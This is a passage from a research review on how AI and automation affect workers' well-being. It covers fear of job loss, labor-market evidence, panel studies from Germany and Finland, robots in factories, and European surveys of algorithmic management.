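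Workers may also fail to realize that AI led to their layoff. James and Pendell point out that many laid-off workers blamed restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, any of which could have followed from a decision about AI that nobody told them about. Employers attributed about 23% of the job cuts they announced in the first half of 2026 to AI, according to Forkast (2026), but only 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup's survey blamed AI. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, told The Spokesman-Review that this result surprised him most.

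Both the believed cause and the real cause of a job loss matter to a study of well-being. If Granulo and his colleagues are right, how much losing a job hurts self-worth depends on what the person believes caused it. A translator whose employer falsely blames AI may feel less humiliated than one who knows that a cheaper translator got the work. But the first translator's chances of finding another job depend on whether software really can do the translating, so a survey that records only her belief would miss the cause of any lasting harm.

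If losing a job to a machine hurts less than losing it to a person, some laid-off workers may also blame AI because that explanation is more comforting. They could then be coping better than other laid-off workers partly because of that comfort. Anger at an employer who seems to be hiding the truth could have the opposite effect.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have asked workers how they would feel if a machine took their job and then asked them again after it had happened, or even to have compared one group's forecasts with another group's experience. Rohenkohl and Clarke (2023), in *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?*, found that existing research on fears of automation and well-being covered only people in work. Because it left out people who had lost their jobs to technology and not found another, it may have underestimated the harm.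 They called for research on this group.

Researchers could fill the gap with a panel like the German one. They would have to ask employed people how satisfied they would expect to be after losing their job to a machine and after losing it to a person. When some of these people later lost their jobs, the researchers would ask who or what had replaced them, check the answer with the employer where possible, and keep recording their life satisfaction whether or not they found work.

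Until then, researchers have to infer the effects from unemployment in general. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of what such evidence implies for AI, warns that AI may eliminate whole categories of jobs, which would make it harder for people with specialized skills to return to work. A forecast as gloomy as the German ones could be accurate for them.

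## Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs

Most people who fear losing their job to AI still have that job. Researchers can check whether these workers are right by tracking whether they lose their jobs, without asking about feelings. But the fear itself may harm workers who end up keeping their jobs.

### How many workers expect to lose their jobs

The fear has grown since 2021, though not steadily. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2023), 22% of American workers worried that technology would soon make their job obsolete, seven points more than in 2021. The share was 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of American adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs across the economy over the next 20 years, up from 64%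 in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Far fewer workers think their own job will probably be eliminated. In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis (2026) analyzed a Gallup panel of employed Americans from 2023 to 2026. In most waves, only 3% to 4% said that new technology, automation, robots or AI was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Adding those who answered "somewhat likely" brought the share to between 14% and 19%.

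Other polls from 2026 gave very different figures. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers to answer with a percentage chance. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covered Britain, and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) asked about whole households.

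| Question | Respondents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your job very likely to be eliminated within five years? | US workers | 3–4% | Makridis |
| Is it somewhat or very likely? | US workers | 19% | Makridis |
| What is the chance that you will lose your job to generative AI within two years? | US workers | 20% on average | Hartley and colleagues |
| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? | US workers | 27% | Saad |
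| Do you worry about AI replacing your own job? | UK workers | 38% | King's College London |
| Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | US adults | 53% | Reuters |
| Do you worry about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI? | UK workers | 69% | King's College London |
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs over 20 years? | US adults | 71% | McClain and Park |

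### Why the figures differ so much

How many workers report fear depends largely on whose job the question is about. Of the British workers in the King's College survey, 69% worried about the economy but only 38% about their own job. These answers are consistent, because someone can expect AI to remove a tenth of all jobs and still reasonably expect to keep their own.

People can also worry about an event without thinking it likely, and most of the questions about worry concern what AI *could* do. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing their job might well say they are worried, but would hardly call the loss very likely.

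The average risk that workers report also differs from the share who expect to lose their jobs. Suppose that of 100 workers, 50 put their risk at 2%, 40 at 30% and 10 at 70%. The average is 20%, but only ten workers think they will probably lose their jobs. The real answers were similarly lopsided. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%, while one in ten of those who did use it put theirs above 50%.

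Wording may not explain the whole difference. People should see more risk over five years than over two, yet respondents expressed less alarm when asked about five years. A 20% risk over two years would grow to 43% over five if it continued at the same rate. If the 19% of Gallup's panel who said their jobs were likely to be eliminated meant a 70% chance, everyone else would have to average about 37% for the panel's average to reach 43%. That is high for people who did not call the event even somewhat likely. Some people probably report a higher risk when asked for a percentage than when asked to describe it in words. Hartley and colleagues also excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI, and those people may have been less afraid.

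### Layoffs and job advertisements so far

Hartley and colleagues also compared workers' fears with what happened in the labor market. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to measure how often people moved from work into unemployment or out of the labor force between early 2021 and late 2025. They tracked hiring by counting job advertisements up to February 2025.

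They then measured each occupation's exposure to AI, which is the extent to which AI can do the occupation's tasks, whether or not a given worker uses it. They took an existing score based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, and used their own survey to convert each occupation's score into a predicted share of workers using AI. Finally, they compared how outcomes changed in more and less exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown.

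For every ten points of predicted AI use, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence intervals ruled out a fall of more than about 8% in advertisements and a rise of more than about 0.37 percentage points in the share becoming unemployed each month.

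Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out" and that the data exclude anything close to the displacement people worry about. The second claim is too strong, because the data are compatible with an effect that many workers would notice, as well as with no effect at all. Only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so an extra 0.37 percentage points would be an increase of a third. Over two years, that would add nearly nine moves into unemployment per 100 workers, and the central estimate of 0.14 points would add about three.

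The result for job advertisements also depends on the measure of exposure. When the researchers substituted a score from the AI company Anthropic, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of predicted use. They give this result less weight because Anthropic built its score largely from how people actually use AI. Firms that were already cutting costs may have pushed their staff to use AI, in which case the cost-cutting would explain both the AI use and the drop in advertisements. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the decline had nothing to do with AI. The layoff results were not statistically significant with either score.

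### Slower hiring

Most later studies also find no surge in layoffs in occupations exposed to AI, but some find other harms. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster.

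Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Horton's *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (2026) reports that 22% of British employers in the King's College survey said they had reduced hiring or cut jobs because of AI.

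Other studies have found no clear effect of AI on employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might be common enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment.

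These findings conflict less than they appear to. A young person who can't get a programming job may take another kind of work or go back to college, so employment in programming can fall without raising unemployment among graduates. But if AI mainly slows hiring, polls about losing a job miss its main effect, because an applicant who isn't hired hasn't lost a job. Slower hiring doesn't make layoffs more likely for people who already have jobs, but it does make them more harmful, since the German workers who lost their jobs seem to have recovered mostly by finding new ones.

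### When the forecasts can be scored

These results cannot show that the forecasts were wrong, because most of the period the forecasts cover has not yet passed. Hartley and colleagues first asked all workers about their risk in March 2026, so those answers cover the period to March 2028, but the labor-market data end in 2025. In earlier waves, only workers who used AI on the job answered the question, and the first of their forecasts end in 2027. Gallup's five-year forecasts from 2023 end in 2028, and those from 2026 end in 2031.

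Few job losses in the first year would not show that workers had overestimated their risk over two years. At a constant risk that adds up to 20% over two years, about 11% of workers would lose their jobs in the first year. But workers who expect AI to keep improving would expect most of the losses near the end of the two years.

Researchers have to score workers' forecasts of job loss across groups, because a single worker who gave a 20% chance and kept the job was not wrong. The forecasts are well calibrated if about one in five of the people who said 20% lost their jobs. "Very likely" has no number attached, so researchers can only test whether people who said it lost their jobs more often than others. Researchers would also have to keep track of people who lost their jobs and establish whether AI was the cause. Some workers may avoid the job loss they predicted because fear led them to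 move to safer jobs in time.

How well workers predict job loss in general is a rough guide to how well they predict losing their jobs to AI. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13% on average. The actual yearly rate was 16%, according to the separate survey that Hartley and colleagues used for comparison, so workers as a group were slightly too optimistic. These averages don't show whether the workers who worried most were the ones most likely to lose their jobs, but they are evidence against the idea that workers habitually exaggerate the danger.

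Workers who forecast job losses from AI are predicting a much larger change. If 16% of workers lose a job each year and everyone faces the same risk, about 29% will lose one over two years. A 20% risk from AI alone would mean that AI caused at least two thirds as many job losses as all causes normally do. Workers can judge ordinary risks from long experience of recessions and closures, but they have almost no experience of being replaced by AI.

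### Learning to fear the tools by using them

Workers feared losing their jobs to AI before any wave of layoffs was visible, so Hartley and colleagues examined whether people's own use of AI explained the fear. Those who used AI at work estimated a 25% risk of losing their job to it, compared with 18% among those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation and of similar age, education, race and gender, each additional ten hours of AI use per week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

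Fear also varied with what people used AI for. Among the less fearful users, 48.5% used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who draft emails with AI see it as a tool that speeds up their work, while programmers see it do the central part of their job.

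If this is right, the fear is a judgment based on evidence, and workers may notice a danger before it shows up in employment statistics. They may also misjudge it, because a programmer can see AI write good code without knowing how many programmers the firm will want next year. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell which is happening. Fear may also come first, leading people who feel threatened to practice more with the tools.

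Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports a similar pattern in Gallup's panel. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as those who used it a few times a month or year. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave their employer the highest rating for respect than among the rest. Management made little difference to fear among people who seldom used AI.

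Makridis reads this as evidence that managers can calm fears, for example by explaining what AI means for each person's role. Gallup sells management advice, so this conclusion suits its business. Employers who treat people with respect may also be less inclined to replace them, in which case their workers are less afraid because their jobs are safer. If a manager reassures people whose jobs are at risk, those workers will feel better for now, but their forecasts will become less accurate.

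### What the fear costs while people still have their jobs

Makridis also compared the same workers in the Gallup panel at different times. When they thought their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated, their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower, their engagement with work 0.20 lower, and their burnout 0.18 higher than when they did not. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. These differences are modest for any one person, but the fear is common.

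Workers' fear of losing their jobs also harms employers. Hans De Witte, who researches job insecurity, told Fortune (2026) that there is "massive empirical evidence" that insecure staff work less hard, contrary to what some employers may hope. Hartley and colleagues say that people who expect a layoff change their spending, whether or not they are laid off.

It is harder to show that the fear causes the distress. Exhausted or depressed people tend to expect the worst, so burnout might produce the fear. Comparing each worker with themselves at different times rules out lasting traits, such as a gloomy temperament, as the explanation, but a new boss or a bad quarter for the company could still make someone more burned out and more afraid.

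In *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of fear on distress among 9,117 Japanese workers who had used AI. About 17% agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about AI replacing their job. The researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects distress only by changing how afraid people are. They chose the International Labour Organization's index of how far AI could automate each occupation, because a worker's mood cannot change the occupation's score. If people in high-scoring occupations are more afraid and more distressed, fear is the likely cause of the distress, provided that nothing else about those occupations is distressing.

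By this method, fear made work feel less engaging and less meaningful. The evidence on mental health was weaker. With the main index, fear had no significant effect on psychological distress in the whole sample, but it did among workers aged 35 or under and among the self-employed, of whom there were only 587. With a Japanese index of automation risk instead, the effect was significant in the whole sample. In a simpler version of the main analysis, each additional point of fear on a seven-point scale raised distress by an estimated 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 24, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 2.

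The method also seems to pick up more than fear. In the simpler analysis, each step up in fear lowered engagement by 2.1 points on a scale from 3 to 12. Going from no fear to the greatest fear would then lower engagement by almost 13 points, but the scale spans only nine. This is probably because exposed occupations differ in other ways. Office clerks, for example, have highly exposed jobs and might find them dull with or without AI. Yamada and colleagues adjusted for education, income and type of employment, but could not use their data to compare workers within the same broad occupation. They also argue that the index measures what AI could do, not whether anyone has introduced it. In the American data, though, exposure strongly predicted use, and using AI can change how a job feels even to someone who isn't afraid of it.

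Fear probably adds to distress and distress to fear, but neither study can show how much each effect contributes to the link between them. Researchers could learn more by giving a random half of a group of workers credible information about their risk of losing their jobs to AI, then tracking everyone's fear and well-being.

Even a small effect of fear on life satisfaction could matter because so many workers are afraid. Suppose that 19 workers in 100 spend five years in fear and that it lowers their life satisfaction by 0.1 points. Together they lose 9.5 point-years, where a point-year is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If four of the 100 lose their jobs to AI and each loses 2 point-years as a result, the total loss from unemployment is 8 point-years. The fear would then do more harm in total than the job losses, but if it lowered life satisfaction by only 0.05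 points, it would do less, at 4.75 point-years. These figures are invented, since neither Makridis nor Yamada and colleagues report the effect of fear on life satisfaction.

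## Workers who kept their jobs while machines changed them

Most workers at the Dutch firms that automated stayed with their employer. Workers who stay need to forecast how their job will feel once a machine does part of it. Researchers have seldom asked workers about this beforehand, but one group did in 1981, at a factory about to install its first robot.

### A factory before and after its first robot

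Argote, Goodman and Schkade (1983), in *The Human Side of Robotics*, studied a metalworking plant with about 1,000 employees. A robot was going to load and unload two milling machines in a department of 40 people. The researchers interviewed 37 of them about two and a half months before the robot started work, and 25 of those 37 again two and a half months after. In the first interviews they asked how the robot would affect things such as accidents, costs and product quality, and in the second they asked how it had affected them.

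Before the robot arrived, 41% of the workers expected it to make accidents less likely and 11% expected it to make them more likely. Afterwards, only 21% thought it had made accidents less likely, and 29% thought it had made them more likely. Opinions about costs and quality also worsened significantly. Of the eight outcomes the researchers asked about both times, workers viewed six less favorably after the robot arrived. They had been too optimistic, unlike the newly unemployed Germans, who had been too pessimistic.

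These forecasts were mostly about the plant, though, not anyone's feelings. Workers predicted the effect on the work itself more accurately. They had expected the robot to make the job easier and less boring, and afterwards they generally said it had reduced fatigue and the number of boring jobs.

Some of their optimism may have come from knowing little about robots. Many said they had learned about them from *Star Wars* and television. Management organized talks and a demonstration, but fewer than half of the workers saw the demonstration, and they said the weekly meetings taught them little. The second interviews also took place while the plant was still getting the robot to run properly, so later interviews might have found more favorable opinions.

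Only three people, one on each shift, operated the robot. They reported being about as satisfied with most aspects of the job as before, and they were glad to be rid of the heavy lifting. But they felt more stress, because they had to keep an expensive and unfamiliar machine running, and they had less time to talk to anyone. One described feeling isolated.

The operators also compared themselves with the robot. Before it arrived, people at the plant had wondered whether a quick worker could beat it, and by the second visit they had accepted that nobody could. This does not fit well with Granulo and his colleagues' view that people compare themselves mainly with other people. A worker who stands beside a robot all day may find it harder to avoid the comparison than someone who only imagines a robot.

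Charles Walker had described a similar change at a steel company's pipe mill in Lorain, Ohio, in his 1957 book *Toward the Automatic Factory*. Nine men in the new mill made four times as much pipe as 25 men had made before, or about 11 times as much per man. Walker interviewed the crew over three years. In *Has the Machine Outstripped Us?*, a review in a socialist magazine, Chester (1958) reports that the men had once come home physically tired but now came home with nervous fatigue, because they had to watch constantly for breakdowns. They grew into a close crew, but felt that management gained far more from the mill than they did. Chester gives no figures for their satisfaction, so it is unclear whether they felt better or worse overall.

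### German workers in occupations exposed to AI

The longest comparison for AI uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which also recorded unemployed people's forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) analyzed answers from about 16,000 workers between 2000 and 2020.

Giuntella and his co-authors first had to decide who was exposed to AI. In 2020, workers in the survey reported how often they used digital systems that process things like speech, images and text. The questions described what the systems do, so workers did not need to know what counts as AI. The researchers calculated the share of workers in each occupation who used these systems at least weekly, and classed occupations above the median as exposed. They then assigned each worker to their first occupation on record in the survey, and included only people who had started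 before 2000, because AI could not have influenced their choice of occupation.

The study then compared how the two groups changed after 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI in larger numbers. For example, if average life satisfaction rose from 7.0 to 7.1 among exposed workers and from 6.8 to 7.0 among the others, the estimated effect of exposure would be 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points, even though the exposed workers would still be more satisfied. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The German data give this assumption some support, because the gap between the groups showed no significant trend before 2015.

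After 2015, the life satisfaction of exposed workers fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to other workers, and their job satisfaction by 0.05. If a standard deviation is about 1.8 points, as in the study of the unemployed, the loss of life satisfaction is about 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10, roughly an eighth of the loss associated with unemployment in the same data. Exposed workers also became 14% more likely to be very concerned about their job security. Their mental health, anxiety and rate of diagnosed depression did not change measurably. Satisfaction fell mostly among workers with a mid-level education.

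The version published two years later, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), instead found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health and their satisfaction with it had improved, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

Both versions use the same survey, cover the same years and make the same kind of comparison, so the difference can't come from anything that happened to the workers. Part of it is only in how the result is described, since a loss of 0.07 points is not sizeable and the 2023 version also called the effect relatively small. The rest probably comes from how the researchers sorted occupations into exposed and unexposed. In 2023 they relied on workers' own reports from a single year, which they listed among the study's limitations. A loss this small can easily disappear when a few large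 occupations change groups. The later version is the better guide, and it makes it hard to argue that AI had noticeably lowered the average exposed German worker's satisfaction by 2020.

The average may hide a larger effect on a few people. Only about 10% of German firms used AI in 2021, but the 2023 analysis counted 62% of its workers as exposed, so many of them are unlikely to have worked with it. If the share of workers who worked with AI was 20 percentage points higher in exposed occupations than in others, and AI had no effect on anyone else, an average loss of 0.07 points would mean a loss of 0.35 points for each worker affected. Benefits to some workers could also have offset harm to others. Because everyone in the sample had started work before 2000, the results provide little evidence about young workers.

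### Finnish workers and the first year of ChatGPT

In 2023, Statistics Finland asked employees directly whether they used AI. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analyzes the answers of 5,742 employees. About 9% worked with AI themselves, 19% had it at their workplace but did not use it, and 71% said their workplace had none.

On a job-satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, people who used AI scored 0.13 points higher than people in workplaces without it. Much of this gap arose because AI users tend to have better jobs. When Bryson and colleagues compared people with similar occupations, education, health and other characteristics, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.14 points, so AI use might slightly reduce job satisfaction or modestly increase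 it.

AI users did score higher on work engagement, which the survey measured by asking whether people felt enthusiastic, absorbed and energetic at work. After the same adjustments, their advantage was 12% of a standard deviation. Among those who said AI was definitely an essential part of their work, it was 36%, though only 99 people gave that answer. The survey recorded AI use and engagement at the same time, so it can't show which came first. People who are enthusiastic about their work may be the first to try new tools.

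Research from other countries has often found that satisfaction rises with AI, or that it rises with moderate use and falls with heavy use. Bryson and colleagues point out that much of this work relies on reviews that employees chose to post on Glassdoor, and usually infers AI use from a person's occupation. They suggest that Finland's strong safety net and high level of trust may also soften both the good and bad effects of AI. This is plausible, but they would need data from a country where workers are less protected to test it.

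The share of Finnish employees who thought that technology might soon replace their work was almost the same in 2018 (7.9%) and 2023 (7.8%). Statistics Finland switched from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire between the two surveys, and people may answer such a question differently when they are alone, so the switch could have hidden a small change. In 2023, the fear was more common among AI users (15.5%) than among people in workplaces without AI (5.4%).

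Bryson and colleagues then used government records to follow the people surveyed in 2018. Those who had feared replacement were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or stop working over the next five years. The exception was a difference in unemployment in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Fear of replacement was therefore a poor predictor of these changes. But only about 300 people had expressed it, too few to detect a small difference in risk, and most of the five years came before ChatGPT was released.

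### The missing years since 2023

The German data end before generative AI, and the Finnish survey took place in its first full year. AI use has spread a great deal since then. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues estimate that 51.7% of employed American adults were using AI at work in March 2026 (*Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, 2026). They also measured life satisfaction, loneliness and distress, but their survey covered a single month, so it cannot show how people felt before they started using AI.

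The same difficulty affects *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, an analysis of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Those with more exposure to AI at work reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The data did not support the researchers' hypothesis that exposure does harm by making people feel threatened. The measure of exposure also included software that allocates work and tracks employees, so the lower satisfaction may have more to do with supervision than with AI tools that people use themselves.

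No published panel seems to have tracked people's life satisfaction as they took up generative AI between 2024 and 2026. The Gallup panel covers most of these years, but Makridis used it to study the fear of job loss, not what happens when AI enters people's work. Anyone who says the technology has made work better or worse over that period is relying on single surveys or short experiments.

### How people feel while they work with AI

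Experiments can show whether AI changes how a task feels, because researchers decide who gets to use it. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which they gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, and introduced a randomly chosen half to ChatGPT before the second task. Those with ChatGPT finished faster, produced better work and reported more satisfaction. They also became more worried and more excited about automation.

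So the same tool can make people's current work more pleasant and their future more worrying. This may help explain why survey questions about daily tasks give such a different impression from questions about job security. The German workers in exposed occupations likewise became more worried about their jobs without becoming more anxious or depressed.

In a more recent study, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, mental health clinicians rated how they felt when assessing patients, including how energetic, confident, stressed and anxious they were. On a scale from 0 to 6, they averaged 4.7 when an AI tool had supplied information about the patient and 3.8 when they had only traditional information, such as a family doctor's referral. The difference is large, but it concerns how they felt about one part of their work. Much of a clinician's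 unease before an assessment presumably comes from not knowing enough about the patient, and a better patient form might relieve some of it without AI.

Neither study can show how people feel once the tool is routine and the employer has adjusted to it. The participants in the writing experiment had no manager who could assign them more work when they finished faster. Chester reports that the views of Walker's steelworkers, who did have such managers, changed over the three years as management raised production. Workers may enjoy finishing early only until their workload first increases.

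This assessment should exclude a widely reported finding that AI makes scientists less satisfied. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 2024 that most researchers at a large materials laboratory had become less satisfied with their work after the laboratory introduced an AI tool. MIT disowned the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

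### Robots, injuries and mental health

Industrial robots have been in use much longer than generative AI, and there is fairly strong evidence that they reduce injuries and physical strain. Gihleb, Giuntella and others found in 2022 that American workplaces had fewer injuries in areas that adopted more robots. In Germany, robots made jobs less physically demanding, and AI may have done so too.

In their 2023 review of earlier research, Giuntella and colleagues report that robots harmed mental health in the United States but that there was no sign of this in Germany. They suggest that strong unions and legal protection against dismissal explain why German workers fared better. But the American research compares whole areas, including people who lost their jobs or could not find one, so it can't show that robots harmed the workers who stayed. Some of the difference between the countries may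 reflect how many people in each were forced out of work.

Research from China suggests that workers' mental health improved. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, combined a national household survey with data on how far each city's industry had adopted AI. Workers had fewer mental health problems where adoption was greater, and the researchers attribute part of the effect to changes in pay and in how hard people had to work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* reports a similar result for factory workers in 2018, with larger gains among low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. It attributes the gains to a better working environment, which could explain why low-skilled workers gained more if their conditions had been the worst. But it uses a single year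 of data, and factories that could afford AI in 2018 may already have been better places to work.

Other researchers have studied how easily a machine could do a person's job, whether or not the job has been automated, with mixed results. Giuntella and colleagues cite an American analysis in which workers in highly automatable jobs reported less stress but poorer health, almost the reverse of what the robot operators described in 1981. Rohenkohl and Clarke describe an Australian panel in which people with more routine jobs were less satisfied with life in some industries, such as retail, but not in the workforce as a whole. Routine jobs differ from others in many ways, including pay and physical strain, so these results may reflect routine work more than automation.

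Surveys taken after a machine arrives also miss the people who have left. Rohenkohl and Clarke note that workplace surveys from the early years of office computers tended to find that job satisfaction had improved, but usually covered only the staff who remained. The Chinese factory survey may have the same bias. The German panel is less exposed to it because it classified people by their first occupation, even if they later changed jobs.

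### What workers expected for the quality of their jobs

Polls about AI and work usually ask whether people are worried. *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress* cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 52% of workers were worried about AI's impact on their jobs and 33% felt overwhelmed. Such answers do not show whether people expect to lose their job or to like it less.

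Workers give more positive answers when asked about particular features of their jobs. In 2024, MIT researchers led by Ben Armstrong surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries about technologies such as robots and AI. Assembly Magazine reports that more workers saw potential benefits than potential drawbacks, and that they thought automation was good for their safety, comfort, pay and autonomy.

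The optimism about safety seems justified for robots, since injuries fell. The effect on comfort is less clear because the robot operators and Walker's steelworkers both had less physical strain but more mental strain. A worker who expects only the drop in physical strain will be too hopeful. The Dutch records showed no strong sign of lower daily wages, but that falls short of the gain people expected.

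Comparing a poll with separate studies doesn't show how far off people's predictions were, and some people in the MIT survey were probably describing technology they already used. Still, workers are not uniformly gloomy about what machines will do to their jobs, and those who keep their jobs have not, on average, become much less satisfied with their lives, at least in the years the panels cover. Anyone who kept their job but had expected AI to make it miserable would probably have been too pessimistic in Germany before 2020 or in Finland in 2023.

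Expectations also varied with people's circumstances. In the MIT survey, workers who felt valued by their employer or whose jobs involved solving complex problems were more likely to see new technology as beneficial. They may be more contented people, but they could also be right about their own workplaces. Bryson and colleagues cite research on Polish financial workers whose job satisfaction depended more on leadership and organizational support than on their own enthusiasm for AI. To predict how they will feel about a new machine, workers have to predict how their employer will use it, and those who have worked there for years have some evidence of how it behaves.

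## Being managed by software

Employers also use software to do part of a manager's job, which is called algorithmic management. The software assigns work, sets schedules, monitors people or evaluates them. It may use AI, but it can also be much simpler, such as a program that fills a weekly rota by fixed rules.

### In a warehouse, on a delivery route and in an office

Warehouse workers may get instructions from a handheld or wearable device while scanners record how fast they work. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes conveyor-belt scanners that monitored whether workers were inspecting hundreds of items an hour.

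A delivery app does more of a manager's job. *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* (Zhang, Ling and Yang, 2026) describes how the Chinese apps work. The software picks a driver for each order based on where the driver, restaurant and customer are, then plans the route and sets a deadline. It also ranks drivers by performance, and the ranking affects their pay.

Office software can record keystrokes, screens, calls and emails, and compare each person's output with a benchmark. A human manager often then acts on the figures. Bussewitz reports that a clinic tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments, and that managers then told her to spend less time with patients. Some software responds immediately. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes a chatbot in the headsets of Burger King staff that tracks whether cashiers say please and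 thank you.

### What people expect

The most detailed forecasts date from December 2022, when Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). Pew asked what would happen if employers used AI to collect and analyze information about how people do their jobs. According to Pew's *Americans’ views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers*, 81% thought workers would definitely or probably feel inappropriately watched, and 66% expected the information to be misused. But about half also expected better security at work, and 41% thought employers would evaluate everyone in the same way.

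In Pew's survey, 61% of respondents opposed tracking workers' movements and 51% opposed recording what people do on their computers, but more favored monitoring how employees drive on the job (43%) than opposed it (34%). Pew did not ask about software that sets schedules or assigns tasks, so its results can't be compared with workers' experience of such software.

Most respondents were imagining something they knew little about, since 62% had heard nothing about employers using AI in this way. Full-time workers opposed the tracking of movements more often (68%) than people without a job (54%), but Pew did not report results by whether people's own employers monitored them. Pew also asked how "workers" would feel, not how the respondents themselves would feel. This may matter because people's reactions to losing a job to a robot depended heavily on whose job it was.

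No newer survey seems to have repeated Pew's questions. The closest is Progress Michigan's *New Poll* (2026), in which 82% of the Michigan residents polled were concerned about employers using AI to monitor employees and set wages. The question combined monitoring and wage-setting, so the 82% may include people worried about only one of them. The group that commissioned the poll supports regulation.

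*AI at Work* (2026) reports a national survey of American workers by Groundwork Collaborative, also an advocacy group. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. Workers' expectations for their own jobs were more mixed. Among those with a college degree, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. But the survey was about AI in general, so it can't show what people expect from being managed by it.

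### What European employees report

Two large surveys have asked Europeans whether software already manages them. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, ran one in 2024, interviewing more than 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries (Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026)). Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that 19% of employees in the EU said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one determined their working hours.

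Employees in all three groups were more likely than others to have what Eurofound calls job strain, meaning that their job's demands exceed the resources it gives them to cope. The link was strongest for scheduling and monitoring and weakest for task allocation. Monitoring was the practice most consistently associated with poorer health and well-being. Among people with strained jobs, those whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the strain alone would predict, though Eurofound describes this additional effect as small.

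People with automated schedules had more strained jobs, but among people in strained jobs, automated scheduling was associated with slightly less harm to well-being. This result was borderline statistically significant. Perhaps employers automate schedules mostly in jobs with difficult hours, and the software makes those hours a little more predictable. Automated task allocation made no difference to how much strain harmed well-being.

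The other survey, AIM-WORK, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Interviewers telephoned 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025 (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, 2025). Software automatically allocated the working time of 24% of workers and the tasks of 21%, and it monitored the working hours of 37%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). The 24% figure is more than twice Eurofound's, probably because a program can allocate a shift without the worker feeling that it determines their hours. Estimates of the share of workers exposed to any algorithmic management also vary. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation,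 artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) puts it at 42.3%.

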